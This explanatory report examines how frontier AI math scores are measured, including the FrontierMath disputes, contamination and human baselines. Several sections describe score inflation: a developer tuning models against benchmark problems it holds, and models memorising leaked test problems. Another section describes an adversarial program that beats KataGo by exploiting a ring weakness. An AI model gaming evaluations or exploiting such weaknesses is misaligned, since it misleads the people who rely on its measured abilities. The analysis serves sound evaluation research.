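Ballon and colleagues then set the tagged problems aside and had both judges mark five models' answers to the other 4,181. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini did the marking, but not when Omni-Judge did. The judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored GPT-5 about two points higher. An evaluator using Omni-Judge would therefore have underrated some models much more than others. GPT-5 mini's marking showed no obvious bias toward OpenAI's own model, since it put Google's first.

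To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding cases with a faulty problem or key, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it did not recognise equivalent answers. In one case the key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because only one of them involved rounding. A script comparing them for a few values of n would have found no difference.

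Another 14 of the 100 disagreements involved errors in the dataset, even though the team had already cleaned it. In eleven, the key was wrong or incomplete. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but infinitely many other pairs also work, such as (9, 2), since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the condition m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which covers them all. Omni-Judge accepted this answer, though for bad reasons, while GPT-5 mini, following its instructions to trust the key, marked the answer wrong.

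## Checking who ran the test and who had seen the problems

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3-mini model could solve over 32% of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI tested the same model at the same effort setting and measured 11%. The 21-point gap is far too large to be due to chance on a test of this size, so the two organisations must have tested the model under different conditions.

### Two scores for o3-mini and o3

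OpenAI (2025) said o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on its first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. OpenAI called the number provisional, and its chart showed only the model's performance without tools.

The larger o3 model had a similar history. In December 2024, OpenAI showed a score of just over 25%, compared with a previous best of about 2%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse pointed out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December.

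Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested three possible reasons for the gaps. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on a different set of problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI has publicly confirmed little of this:

| Possible reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful harness | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
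| More computing per problem | Confirmed for the December version in general, but not for its FrontierMath run | Not confirmed |
| Different set of problems | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Different model | Confirmed | No sign of this |

The difference in problem sets cannot fully explain the gap between o3-mini's scores. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers, and 11% of 290 is about 32. Epoch AI later set ten problems aside as public examples. If the rest of the 180 stayed in the private set, OpenAI's run would have scored at least 48 out of 290, or 17%, even without solving any of the newer problems.

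Tools are not an obvious explanation either, because Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python. More computing is a more plausible explanation, since OpenAI shared some of the reasoning from its high-scoring run with Epoch AI, and it was extremely long. But when Epoch AI later gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens, the score rose by only four points, so more computing may not have been enough by itself.

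Separate evidence suggests that the model version and computing budget affected o3's scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the December version with the released one on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize ran all these tests itself, so the drop did not come from a change of evaluator. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that the product did not offer the computing available to the December version.

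OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been an accurate score for a system the public never got to use. As a forecast of the released o3's score, it was too high by a factor of more than two.

### Where developers' scores hold up

Developers' scores on simpler tests are usually much closer to independent ones. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers:

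| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

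Six of the seven developers that published a score reported a higher one than Epoch AI did, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a slight upward tilt. The significance test could also have missed a real difference of about four to six points, depending on the model. Its standard errors of two to three points include uncertainty about the choice of questions, although everyone used the same questions. Larger discrepancies do occur even on this benchmark, as with the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

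Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a GPQA Diamond test cheaply, which makes an inflated score easy to expose. A FrontierMath score depends much more on tools and computing, and outsiders don't have access to the problems. Even so, OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results have since matched at least once, when both got 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. A developer's score is more credible when the developer describes its test settings and an outside evaluator can test the same model.

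### OpenAI's funding and access

Although Epoch AI is independent of OpenAI as an evaluator, its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

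The public learned of this arrangement in stages. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement on 20 December. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" when those details came out in January 2025.

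Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. They had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a forum post cited by The Decoder. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

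Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirmed that OpenAI had the dataset. He personally thought the 25% score was legitimate, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath and objected that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark and received privileged access in return.

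Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Critics replied that a verbal promise was weak and that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. They also argued that a company can use a benchmark without training on its problems, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. This gives the company guidance that its competitors lack, and it can also inflate the final score, because some changes raise the score only by chance.

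A developer can pay for an evaluation and still get a poor result. Epoch AI disclosed that xAI had paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and had provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, which was 2% on Tier 4. OpenAI's FrontierMath arrangement was more troubling because OpenAI received the problems as well as a score, and readers of the o3 announcement did not know this.

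### What Epoch AI holds back

When OpenAI announced its 25% score for o3, there was no finished held-out set against which to check it. Epoch AI was still finalising one in January 2025. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 on version 1 of the benchmark, Epoch AI described OpenAI's access to the private problems as follows:

| Problems | Total | OpenAI has the question | OpenAI has the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
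| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI withheld only the solutions to 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, but withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems in Tier 4. The Tier 4 set is better protected because a company that has a question can still ask its own staff or models to solve it.

Epoch AI writes in its description of version 2 that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset" of it. It refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. The old counts may no longer apply after the June 2026 corrections.

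### What the held-out comparison can rule out

An evaluator can use a held-out set to look for the effect of access by comparing a model's score on the problems its developer has seen with its score on the held-out problems. If the two sets are equally difficult and access helps, the model should score higher on the problems the developer has seen.

On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the problems that OpenAI could see (25%) than on those it could not (55%). If access made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this unlikely would be about 7%. Nobody has suggested why access would make a model worse, so the gap is probably due to luck, a difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems, or both.

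With so few problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 14 points, so an advantage would normally have to be nearly 30 points to be detectable. But the observed gap was 30 points in the other direction, which is evidence against smaller advantages too. If access had added ten points, the result would be about 40 points from the expected difference, or nearly three standard errors.

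That conclusion depends on the two sets being equally hard. Epoch AI did not say in its announcement how it chose the 20 held-out problems. If they were 40 points easier for GPT-5.4 Pro than the other 28, a ten-point advantage from access would produce exactly the scores Epoch AI observed. Results from models whose developers had no access to either set would show whether the held-out problems are easier.

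On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. We would expect a gap in this direction if having the solutions had helped, but Epoch AI reported that this difference was not significant either. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −4 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with a large one.

The errors in version 1 provide another, unplanned check for memorisation. About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors, and many of their answers were presumably wrong as a result. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions would have reproduced the wrong answers and could have scored close to 100%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52%, below the 57% that a perfect mathematician would have scored by solving only the problems without errors. On Tier 4, it missed 21 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Wholesale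 memorisation is therefore very unlikely, although help from memorised solutions on a few problems would be almost impossible to detect.

Held-out sets also do little to reveal whether a company has used the visible problems to guide development. If this makes a model better at research-level mathematics in general, its score will rise on both sets. The improvement would be real, but a comparison with a company that didn't have those problems would still be unequal.

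More recent results make access to the problems a less plausible explanation for high scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, and Anthropic, its developer, is not known to have had access to the private problems. GPT-6.1 Sol then solved all 41 problems, including every one that Epoch AI still held out. If OpenAI has received no more Tier 4 problems since the GPT-5.4 test, at least 13 were still held out, because version 2 dropped only seven. Even 13 out of 13 gives a 95% Wilson interval of 77% to 100%.

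### How public problems leak into training

A model may have trained on a test's problems even if its developer had no privileged access to them. Training data includes large amounts of web text, which often contains old competition problems and their solutions, so a high score on such problems may partly reflect memorization.

*MathArena* (2025) measured this effect by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American school competition. One year's exam can be harder than another's, so the researchers used students' results to adjust for difficulty. They matched each 2025 score to the 2024 score that gave students the same rank. If a model did much better on the 2024 exam than this predicted, it had probably seen some of the problems.

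Most models beat their expected scores on the 2024 paper by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, beat its expected score by nearly 60%. The gap between the two years was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent competition, probably because its problems appear less often in training data. The method cannot identify which problems a model had seen, and the 2024 paper may have been easier for models than for students. But that would not easily explain why QwQ-32B-Preview beat its expected score by so much more than the other models did.

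To limit contamination, MathArena tests models on competition problems as soon as the organisers release them, and marks any model that came out after the competition as possibly contaminated. Each model answers every question four times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and its score is the average. By May 2025, MathArena had tested 30 models on 149 problems from five competitions. The experiments cost about $2,000 in model fees, so a small independent group could afford to repeat them.

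A model released before a test was held cannot have been trained on that test, but it may have been trained on similar older problems. MathArena found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, and of one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easy and did not affect the overall results.

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on problems like those in the test. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said it had trained the December version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize's headline scores came from a separate "semi-private" set, so the model may not have seen those puzzles, but it had trained extensively on the same kind. The released o3 had no such direct training, which may account for part of its lower score.

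### Does finding the paper count?

GPT-5.4 Pro got a shortcut on one Tier 4 problem from a 2011 preprint. The preprint appeared long before anyone wrote the problem, so it was not a leaked answer key.

When OpenAI (2025) tested its own models o3 and o4-mini with web browsing, it blocked some websites and used another model to watch for cheating. It marked an attempt wrong if the model had consulted a page whose main purpose was to provide the answer to that specific question. It allowed scholarly papers and other sources that "a diligent human might consult", even if they happened to contain the answer.

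By that standard, GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem fairly. Mathematicians look for earlier results before they try to prove something themselves, and recognising that an obscure preprint applies to a new question is a useful skill. The model also had to derive the right answer from the preprint.

However, the author had designed the problem to require work that the model did not do. Its success is good evidence that the model can find and apply existing mathematics, but poor evidence that it could have done that work itself. The same would be true of a person who found the preprint in a library. The solution therefore supports a claim of superhuman breadth of knowledge more than one of superhuman depth.

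Epoch AI wrote only that the model "appeared to have found" the preprint, so it is also unclear whether the model searched for it or remembered it from training. In either case, the problem accounts for only about two points of the 38% score. A test on which many problems had such shortcuts would be harder to interpret.

### Private problems and public checks

Keeping problems private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the results. *MathArena* criticises FrontierMath for this, and adds that selective access gives some organisations an advantage. Only people with access could find the errors in FrontierMath's 338 private problems.

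A score is also harder to interpret when the test problems are private. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini was weaker on other problems than the writer had expected after being impressed by the announced score of 25%. Without access to the FrontierMath problems, he could not tell whether they were easier than he had assumed or whether OpenAI had got more out of its model than an ordinary user could.

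Even private problems are not completely secure, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a company's servers to test a commercial model. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another provider, Fireworks, to protect its data. The service failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which made the result less precise.

MathArena publishes its code, the problems and the models' answers, with a delay if competition organisers ask for one. Outsiders can check every mark, but the problems are no longer safe for testing later models. Few competitions each year are hard enough, and in 2025 MathArena expected leading models to score almost perfectly on the short-answer ones as early as 2026. Evaluators who want fresh problems and public checks need a steady supply of harder problems, for example from mathematicians' unpublished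 research.

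## Finding out what people score on the same problems

The only known human scores on FrontierMath come from a competition at MIT on 30 March 2025. About forty people attempted 23 of the benchmark's problems, and Epoch AI used their results to estimate how people would score on the whole benchmark.

### The competition at MIT

In its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI offered everyone who took part $150 and the best performers a share of $10,000. Applicants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Epoch AI put the participants into eight teams of four or five. Most teams were about half undergraduates and half specialists, and doctoral students working in the field could count as specialists.

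The teams had four and a half hours. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven "general" problems were within reach of a bright undergraduate. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the specialists taking part. Epoch AI dropped an eighth general problem because its author was competing.

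A general problem earned one point and an advanced problem two. Teams also got a bonus point for each of the five areas in which they solved at least one problem, which encouraged them to try problems in every area. The prizes were $1,000, $800 and $400, probably for each member of a winning team, since three team prizes would total only $2,200 of the advertised $10,000.

Epoch AI compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort, then the leading system on FrontierMath:

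| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Range for most teams | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt at each problem | 5 | 22% |
| All eight teams combined | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 23 runs from about 10% to 42%, so it includes both the average team's score and the combined score. Comparing results problem by problem doesn't settle the matter either. Between them, the teams solved all five of o4-mini's problems and three others, and a 3–0 split would happen one time in four between equals.

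The combined score counts every problem that at least one team solved, so it resembles a pass@8 score. Eight attempts raised GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 by 14 points, similar to the teams' 16-point rise from 19% to 35%. The teams mostly solved the same problems and together left 15 unsolved. If each team had independently had a 19% chance on every problem, the eight together would have solved about 81%.

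The average, by contrast, is too low. No team had specialists in all four advanced areas, so some teams faced topology problems without a topologist, whereas a mathematician who needed the answer would ask one. Epoch AI therefore put the human score on these 23 problems between the average and the combined figure, at about 20% to 30%.

### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

The competition contained a much larger share of research-level problems than FrontierMath as a whole. To correct for this, Epoch AI took the success rate in each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the full benchmark. This changed how much each problem counted:

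| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the full benchmark | Weight of one competition problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

The reweighted score was about 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams combined. Epoch AI used these two figures to estimate that people would score between 30% and 50% on the whole benchmark.

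Epoch AI had doubts about this method because it gives o4-mini about 37%, but o4-mini scored only 19% when Epoch AI tested it on the full benchmark. The competition had very few of the easier problems, and they may have been unusually easy for their tiers. Since o4-mini solved five problems, a reweighted score of 37% is possible only if exactly two were from Tier 2. Those two contribute 27 of the 37 points. If o4-mini had missed one of them, its score would have been 23%, much closer to the measured 19%.

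The human figures depend on the same three Tier 2 problems. If they fell in the same proportion as o4-mini's score, from 37% to 19%, the range of 30% to 52% would become 15% to 27%. This correction is crude, but it shows how uncertain the original range is.

Epoch AI also compared scores on just the eight problems that require no more than an undergraduate background. o4-mini and the average team each solved about half of these, and the teams combined solved 75%. The order was much the same as before, but this test was even smaller.

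A shortage of specialists and a lack of time probably held people back in the competition. Specialists were scarce because most participants came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians work in analysis. Each team had between 18 and 22.5 person-hours in total, or less than one per problem, while Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes several hours.

Participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took five to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI argued that more time would help people more than AI systems. Earlier research on machine learning tasks had found that people kept improving after AI systems stopped. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally kept improving on FrontierMath with larger token budgets.

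The choice of problems favoured people, because it reduced the advantage AI systems get from broad knowledge. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it picked problems that needed little background knowledge or matched the participants' expertise. It noted that, for anyone less interested in reasoning in particular, AI systems were "very likely" already superhuman on the full benchmark. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible, because a team without a specialist in analysis would have done badly on the analysis problems the competition left out.

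### Comparing later systems with the 2025 range

Epoch AI expected AI systems to score clearly above the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3, about the same as the reweighted score of all eight teams. Both scores are from the uncorrected version of the benchmark. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same tiers of the corrected version.

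It would be a mistake to set that 87% directly against the 30% to 50%. At the 43% error rate of the uncorrected Tiers 1–3, about ten of the 23 competition problems would have been faulty. Dividing by the share of problems without errors, as Epoch AI does with old AI scores, gives a rough correction for people too:

| Estimate for people on Tiers 1–3 | Average team | All eight teams combined |
|---|---|---|
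| Competition score | 19% | 35% |
| Reweighted by tier | 30% | 52% |
| Reweighted, then scaled down to fit o4-mini's known score | 15% | 27% |
| Reweighted, then adjusted for errors | 53% | 91% |
| Reweighted, with both corrections | 27% | 47% |

Fable 5's 87% is far above every estimate for the average team. It is also above all but one of the estimates for the combined teams. The exception is 91%, so the combined teams may have done better than Fable 5. All of these figures assume that the 23 problems had errors at the same rate as the rest, which Epoch AI has not confirmed.

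A much better comparison would use the 23 problems themselves. Epoch AI could run current systems on the corrected versions and, where only the answer key was wrong, regrade the answers that the teams gave in 2025. The list of mathematics work on Epoch AI's website, which goes up to September 2026, includes neither step and no new test of people. The corrected benchmark has no known human baseline.

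Tier 4 has no human score either, in the original or the corrected version. In May 2025, thirty prominent mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley trying to write Tier 4 problems that they could solve and o4-mini could not, for a reward of $7,500 each, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. They found ten. The mathematicians could solve their own problems, but the meeting did not measure how many of one another's they could solve. Selecting problems that o4-mini failed also made the set harder for AI systems of that kind.

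Ken Ono, who helped lead the meeting and also consulted for Epoch AI, left thinking that such models were already outperforming most of the best graduate students. He had watched o4-mini solve one of his own problems in about ten minutes. His impression is informed, but no graduate students took the test.

A proper human baseline for Tier 4 would be hard to collect. Epoch AI has written that its problems can take experts weeks. Even at one week each, attempting each of the 41 private problems once would take 41 weeks of specialists' time. An evaluator would also need to find people in the right branches of mathematics who had not written the problems.

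### How the design favours one side

Anyone who measures a human baseline faces the same choices Epoch AI faced at MIT, and each choice can raise or lower the human score.

| Choice | Raises the human score | Lowers the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Specialists in the exact subject | Specialists in other subjects, or the general public |
| Time | Days, with time to prepare | Minutes |
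| Tools | Search, code or an AI assistant | Pen and paper |
| Pay | A bonus for right answers | A flat fee |
| Who works together | Teams | Individuals |
| Which score to use | The best or combined score | The average |

*SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, shows how an evaluator can avoid the shortage of specialists that affected the MIT teams. It matched each participant's expertise to the subfield of the questions, and nearly three-quarters of the participants had doctorates. Like the AI systems, the participants answered the questions a second time after receiving background information.

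How people prepare can matter as much as who is recruited. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of choosing good machine learning experiments, hired 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks. Before starting, each spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. The MIT teams had no comparable preparation and had to change subjects several times in an afternoon.

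*TasteVal* also used the best of at least two human attempts on each task as its baseline. This inflates the baseline, just as reporting an AI system's best run inflates its score. If two equally good people's scores on a task each have a standard deviation of ten points, taking the higher one adds nearly six points on average. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, instead uses the average specialist's score. The same AI system could therefore beat the human baseline on *ABC-Bench* but not on *TasteVal*, simply because the baselines are defined differently.

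The meaning of a human baseline depends on whether participants could use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, the two participants could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so their scores are for people working with an AI system. On most tasks, the better of the two human attempts beat the average of three attempts by an agent using the same model. But comparing the better of two attempts with an average favours the people, and across both participants neither side was consistently ahead. Outperforming people who have AI help would be a stronger achievement than outperforming people without it.

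A ban on AI also needs enforcing, because a baseline no longer measures human performance alone if participants secretly use a chatbot. *ABC-Bench*'s designers paid $200 for each finished task, allowed up to five hours, and hired people through a platform that takes screenshots of their work. They also compared the submissions with AI-generated answers. In the MIT competition, everyone had a laptop and an internet connection. The rules banned generative AI, but Epoch AI's account doesn't mention any checks.

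### Specialists and non-specialists on GPQA

On GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, PhD-level specialists answered questions in their own fields. Skilled people from other fields attempted the same questions, with more than 30 minutes for each and unrestricted use of the web. Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *General reasoning benchmark*, gives most of the human scores, and LabIndex, another leaderboard, adds a separate score for specialists on the Diamond subset.

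| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Skilled non-specialists with web access | 34% |
| Specialists in the question's field | 65% |
| The same specialists, discounting clear mistakes | 74% |
| Specialists on the 198 Diamond questions | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on the 198 Diamond questions | 96.3% |

The non-specialists scored 34% on GPQA, only slightly better than chance. If they guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew the answer to about one question in eight. They were able people with plenty of time, so GPQA is a good example of how much human scores depend on who is recruited.

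The published score for "experts" also varies. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the source of Astra's 96.3%, lists 65% for PhD experts beside the Diamond questions, while LabIndex lists 81.3% for that subset. OpenAI has used an expert baseline of 70%.

Specialists did better on Diamond even though it is supposed to be the hardest part of GPQA. The designers chose its questions for quality as well as difficulty, so probably fewer were faulty. If they judged quality partly by whether specialists got a question right, the selection would also have raised the specialists' score.

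In 2024, whether an AI system had overtaken specialists depended on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond, above the baselines of 65%, 70% and 74% but below the 81.3% baseline. Astra scored at least 15 points above all four, so the choice no longer affects claims that it outperforms the average specialist. Those claims still apply only to short multiple-choice questions.

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham called GPQA "clearly saturated". He argued that designers of new tests have to give up at least one of four familiar features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and the assumption that human experts will do better than AI systems.

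### Members of the public on ARC-AGI

The designers of the ARC-AGI tests took the opposite approach and recruited members of the public. In the original version, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave these puzzles to 1,729 people recruited online. Each person got five puzzles, with unlimited time and three attempts at each, and earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus.

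On the harder half of the puzzles, the average score was 47.8% with one attempt and 64.2% with three. But for 98.8% of these puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the puzzle solved it. An AI system that scored 80% would therefore be well above the average person but well below the ten people combined. The December 2024 version of o3 also scored between the average person and the group, though on a different set of puzzles.

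Motivation affects these averages. About a quarter of the participants on the harder half dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if those people had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. A third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested people in person on the next version. The 407 participants worked alone in 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They succeeded in 62% of their attempts at the candidate puzzles. For the puzzles kept after selection, the success rate was 66% across all attempts and 75% when averaged by puzzle.

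They also state that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, which is true because they kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The same kind of selection would change the MIT result. If Epoch AI had kept only the eight problems that at least one team solved, people would have a combined score of 100% and o4-mini would have 63% instead of 22%.

The human panels for ARC-AGI-3 worked in a similar way. ARC Prize tested 486 people on 414 candidate games and kept only games that at least two of ten people had completed on their first try. It excluded people who skipped quickly from game to game. Excluding them would tend to raise the human baseline.

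However, an AI system's score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of games it completes. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system used:

score for a level = (human baseline actions / system's actions)²

Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is ten gets 1% for that level. A person who completed every level but took one and a half times the baseline number of actions on each would score only 44%. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%, and a typical person might not beat Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness.

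The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. It excludes those who gave up, so it represents someone better than the median person who tried. If only two of the ten finished the last level, its baseline comes from those two. ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with the median person tested is therefore probably harder on Astra than it sounds. But participants got their $5 bonus for finishing a game in any number of actions, so they had little reason to save moves. The prompt that ARC Prize gave AI systems at launch also mentioned only winning.

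### What a report on people should include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, has a section on human baselines that would work just as well for mathematics. Evaluators who follow it state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also describe the testing conditions, including the resources available, and any differences from the AI system's test. They have to justify summarising the human scores with anything other than an average or the measure used for the AI system.

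Epoch AI's account of the MIT competition meets most of these requirements, though it gives only an approximate number of participants. Many developers do less well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks reports by three of them against the whole standard, including the parts that don't concern people. The developers supplied many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

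The standard also covers tests without a human baseline. The evaluator should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement. For Tier 4, Epoch AI estimates how long researchers would need, but does not explain why there is no human score.

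## Comparing people and AI systems under the same rules

At the MIT competition, people and o4-mini worked on the same problems but with different time limits and tools. Chess allows a much cleaner comparison because both sides play by the same rules, and nobody has to grade the result or trust an answer key.

### Chess and Go

The Elo system predicts chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Player A's expected score against player B is:

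expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings should each average half a point per game. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should average 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, has been rated about 2,840 in recent years. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated about 3,650 on CCRL, a widely used list of computer ratings. The 810-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.9%, or about one point in 100 games, the equivalent of two draws.

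However, people and programs earn their ratings in separate pools and rarely play each other. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction for games between programs, so the gap between a person's rating and a program's is only a rough guide to their relative strength. But the conclusion would hold even if the programs' ratings were 300 points too high on the human scale, because Carlsen's expected score would still be only about 5%.

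The few direct matches support this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but only by two wins to one with three draws, which could easily have been luck. In 2005 the program Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½. Two years later, Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest despite starting every game a pawn down. Programs have become much stronger since then. Chess programs therefore outperform typical people, average specialists, the best specialists and everyone who has tried, which makes them superhuman in all four senses.

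In Go, programs also play far better than the best professionals, but they have a weakness that ratings like those used in chess would not reveal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

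People could learn the trick, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The program that discovered it loses to ordinary amateurs because it plays badly against any opponent without KataGo's weakness.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which amateurs beat the new program, the new program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who play normally, but an average over normal games does not rule out failures that an opponent can find and repeat. A fixed benchmark has the same limitation, since its problems don't adapt to the system's weaknesses.

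### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants under 20 two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Each solution is a written proof worth up to seven points. In 2024, a Google system solved four problems but took up to three days on some of them, according to the company's account on Willison's weblog. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each reported that their systems had solved the same five problems within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42.

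That was exactly enough for a gold medal. According to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, 67 of the 630 contestants reached gold-medal scores, so about one in nine did as well as the AI systems or better. Five of them had full marks. The result supports the claim that the AI systems outperform typical people and the average contestant, who is already one of the best young mathematicians in their country, but not the claim that they outperform the best contestants.

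OpenAI and Google had different evidence for their scores. OpenAI ran its own test, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes as two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. AFP (2025) reported that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points in a statement that Google released and Dawn quoted.

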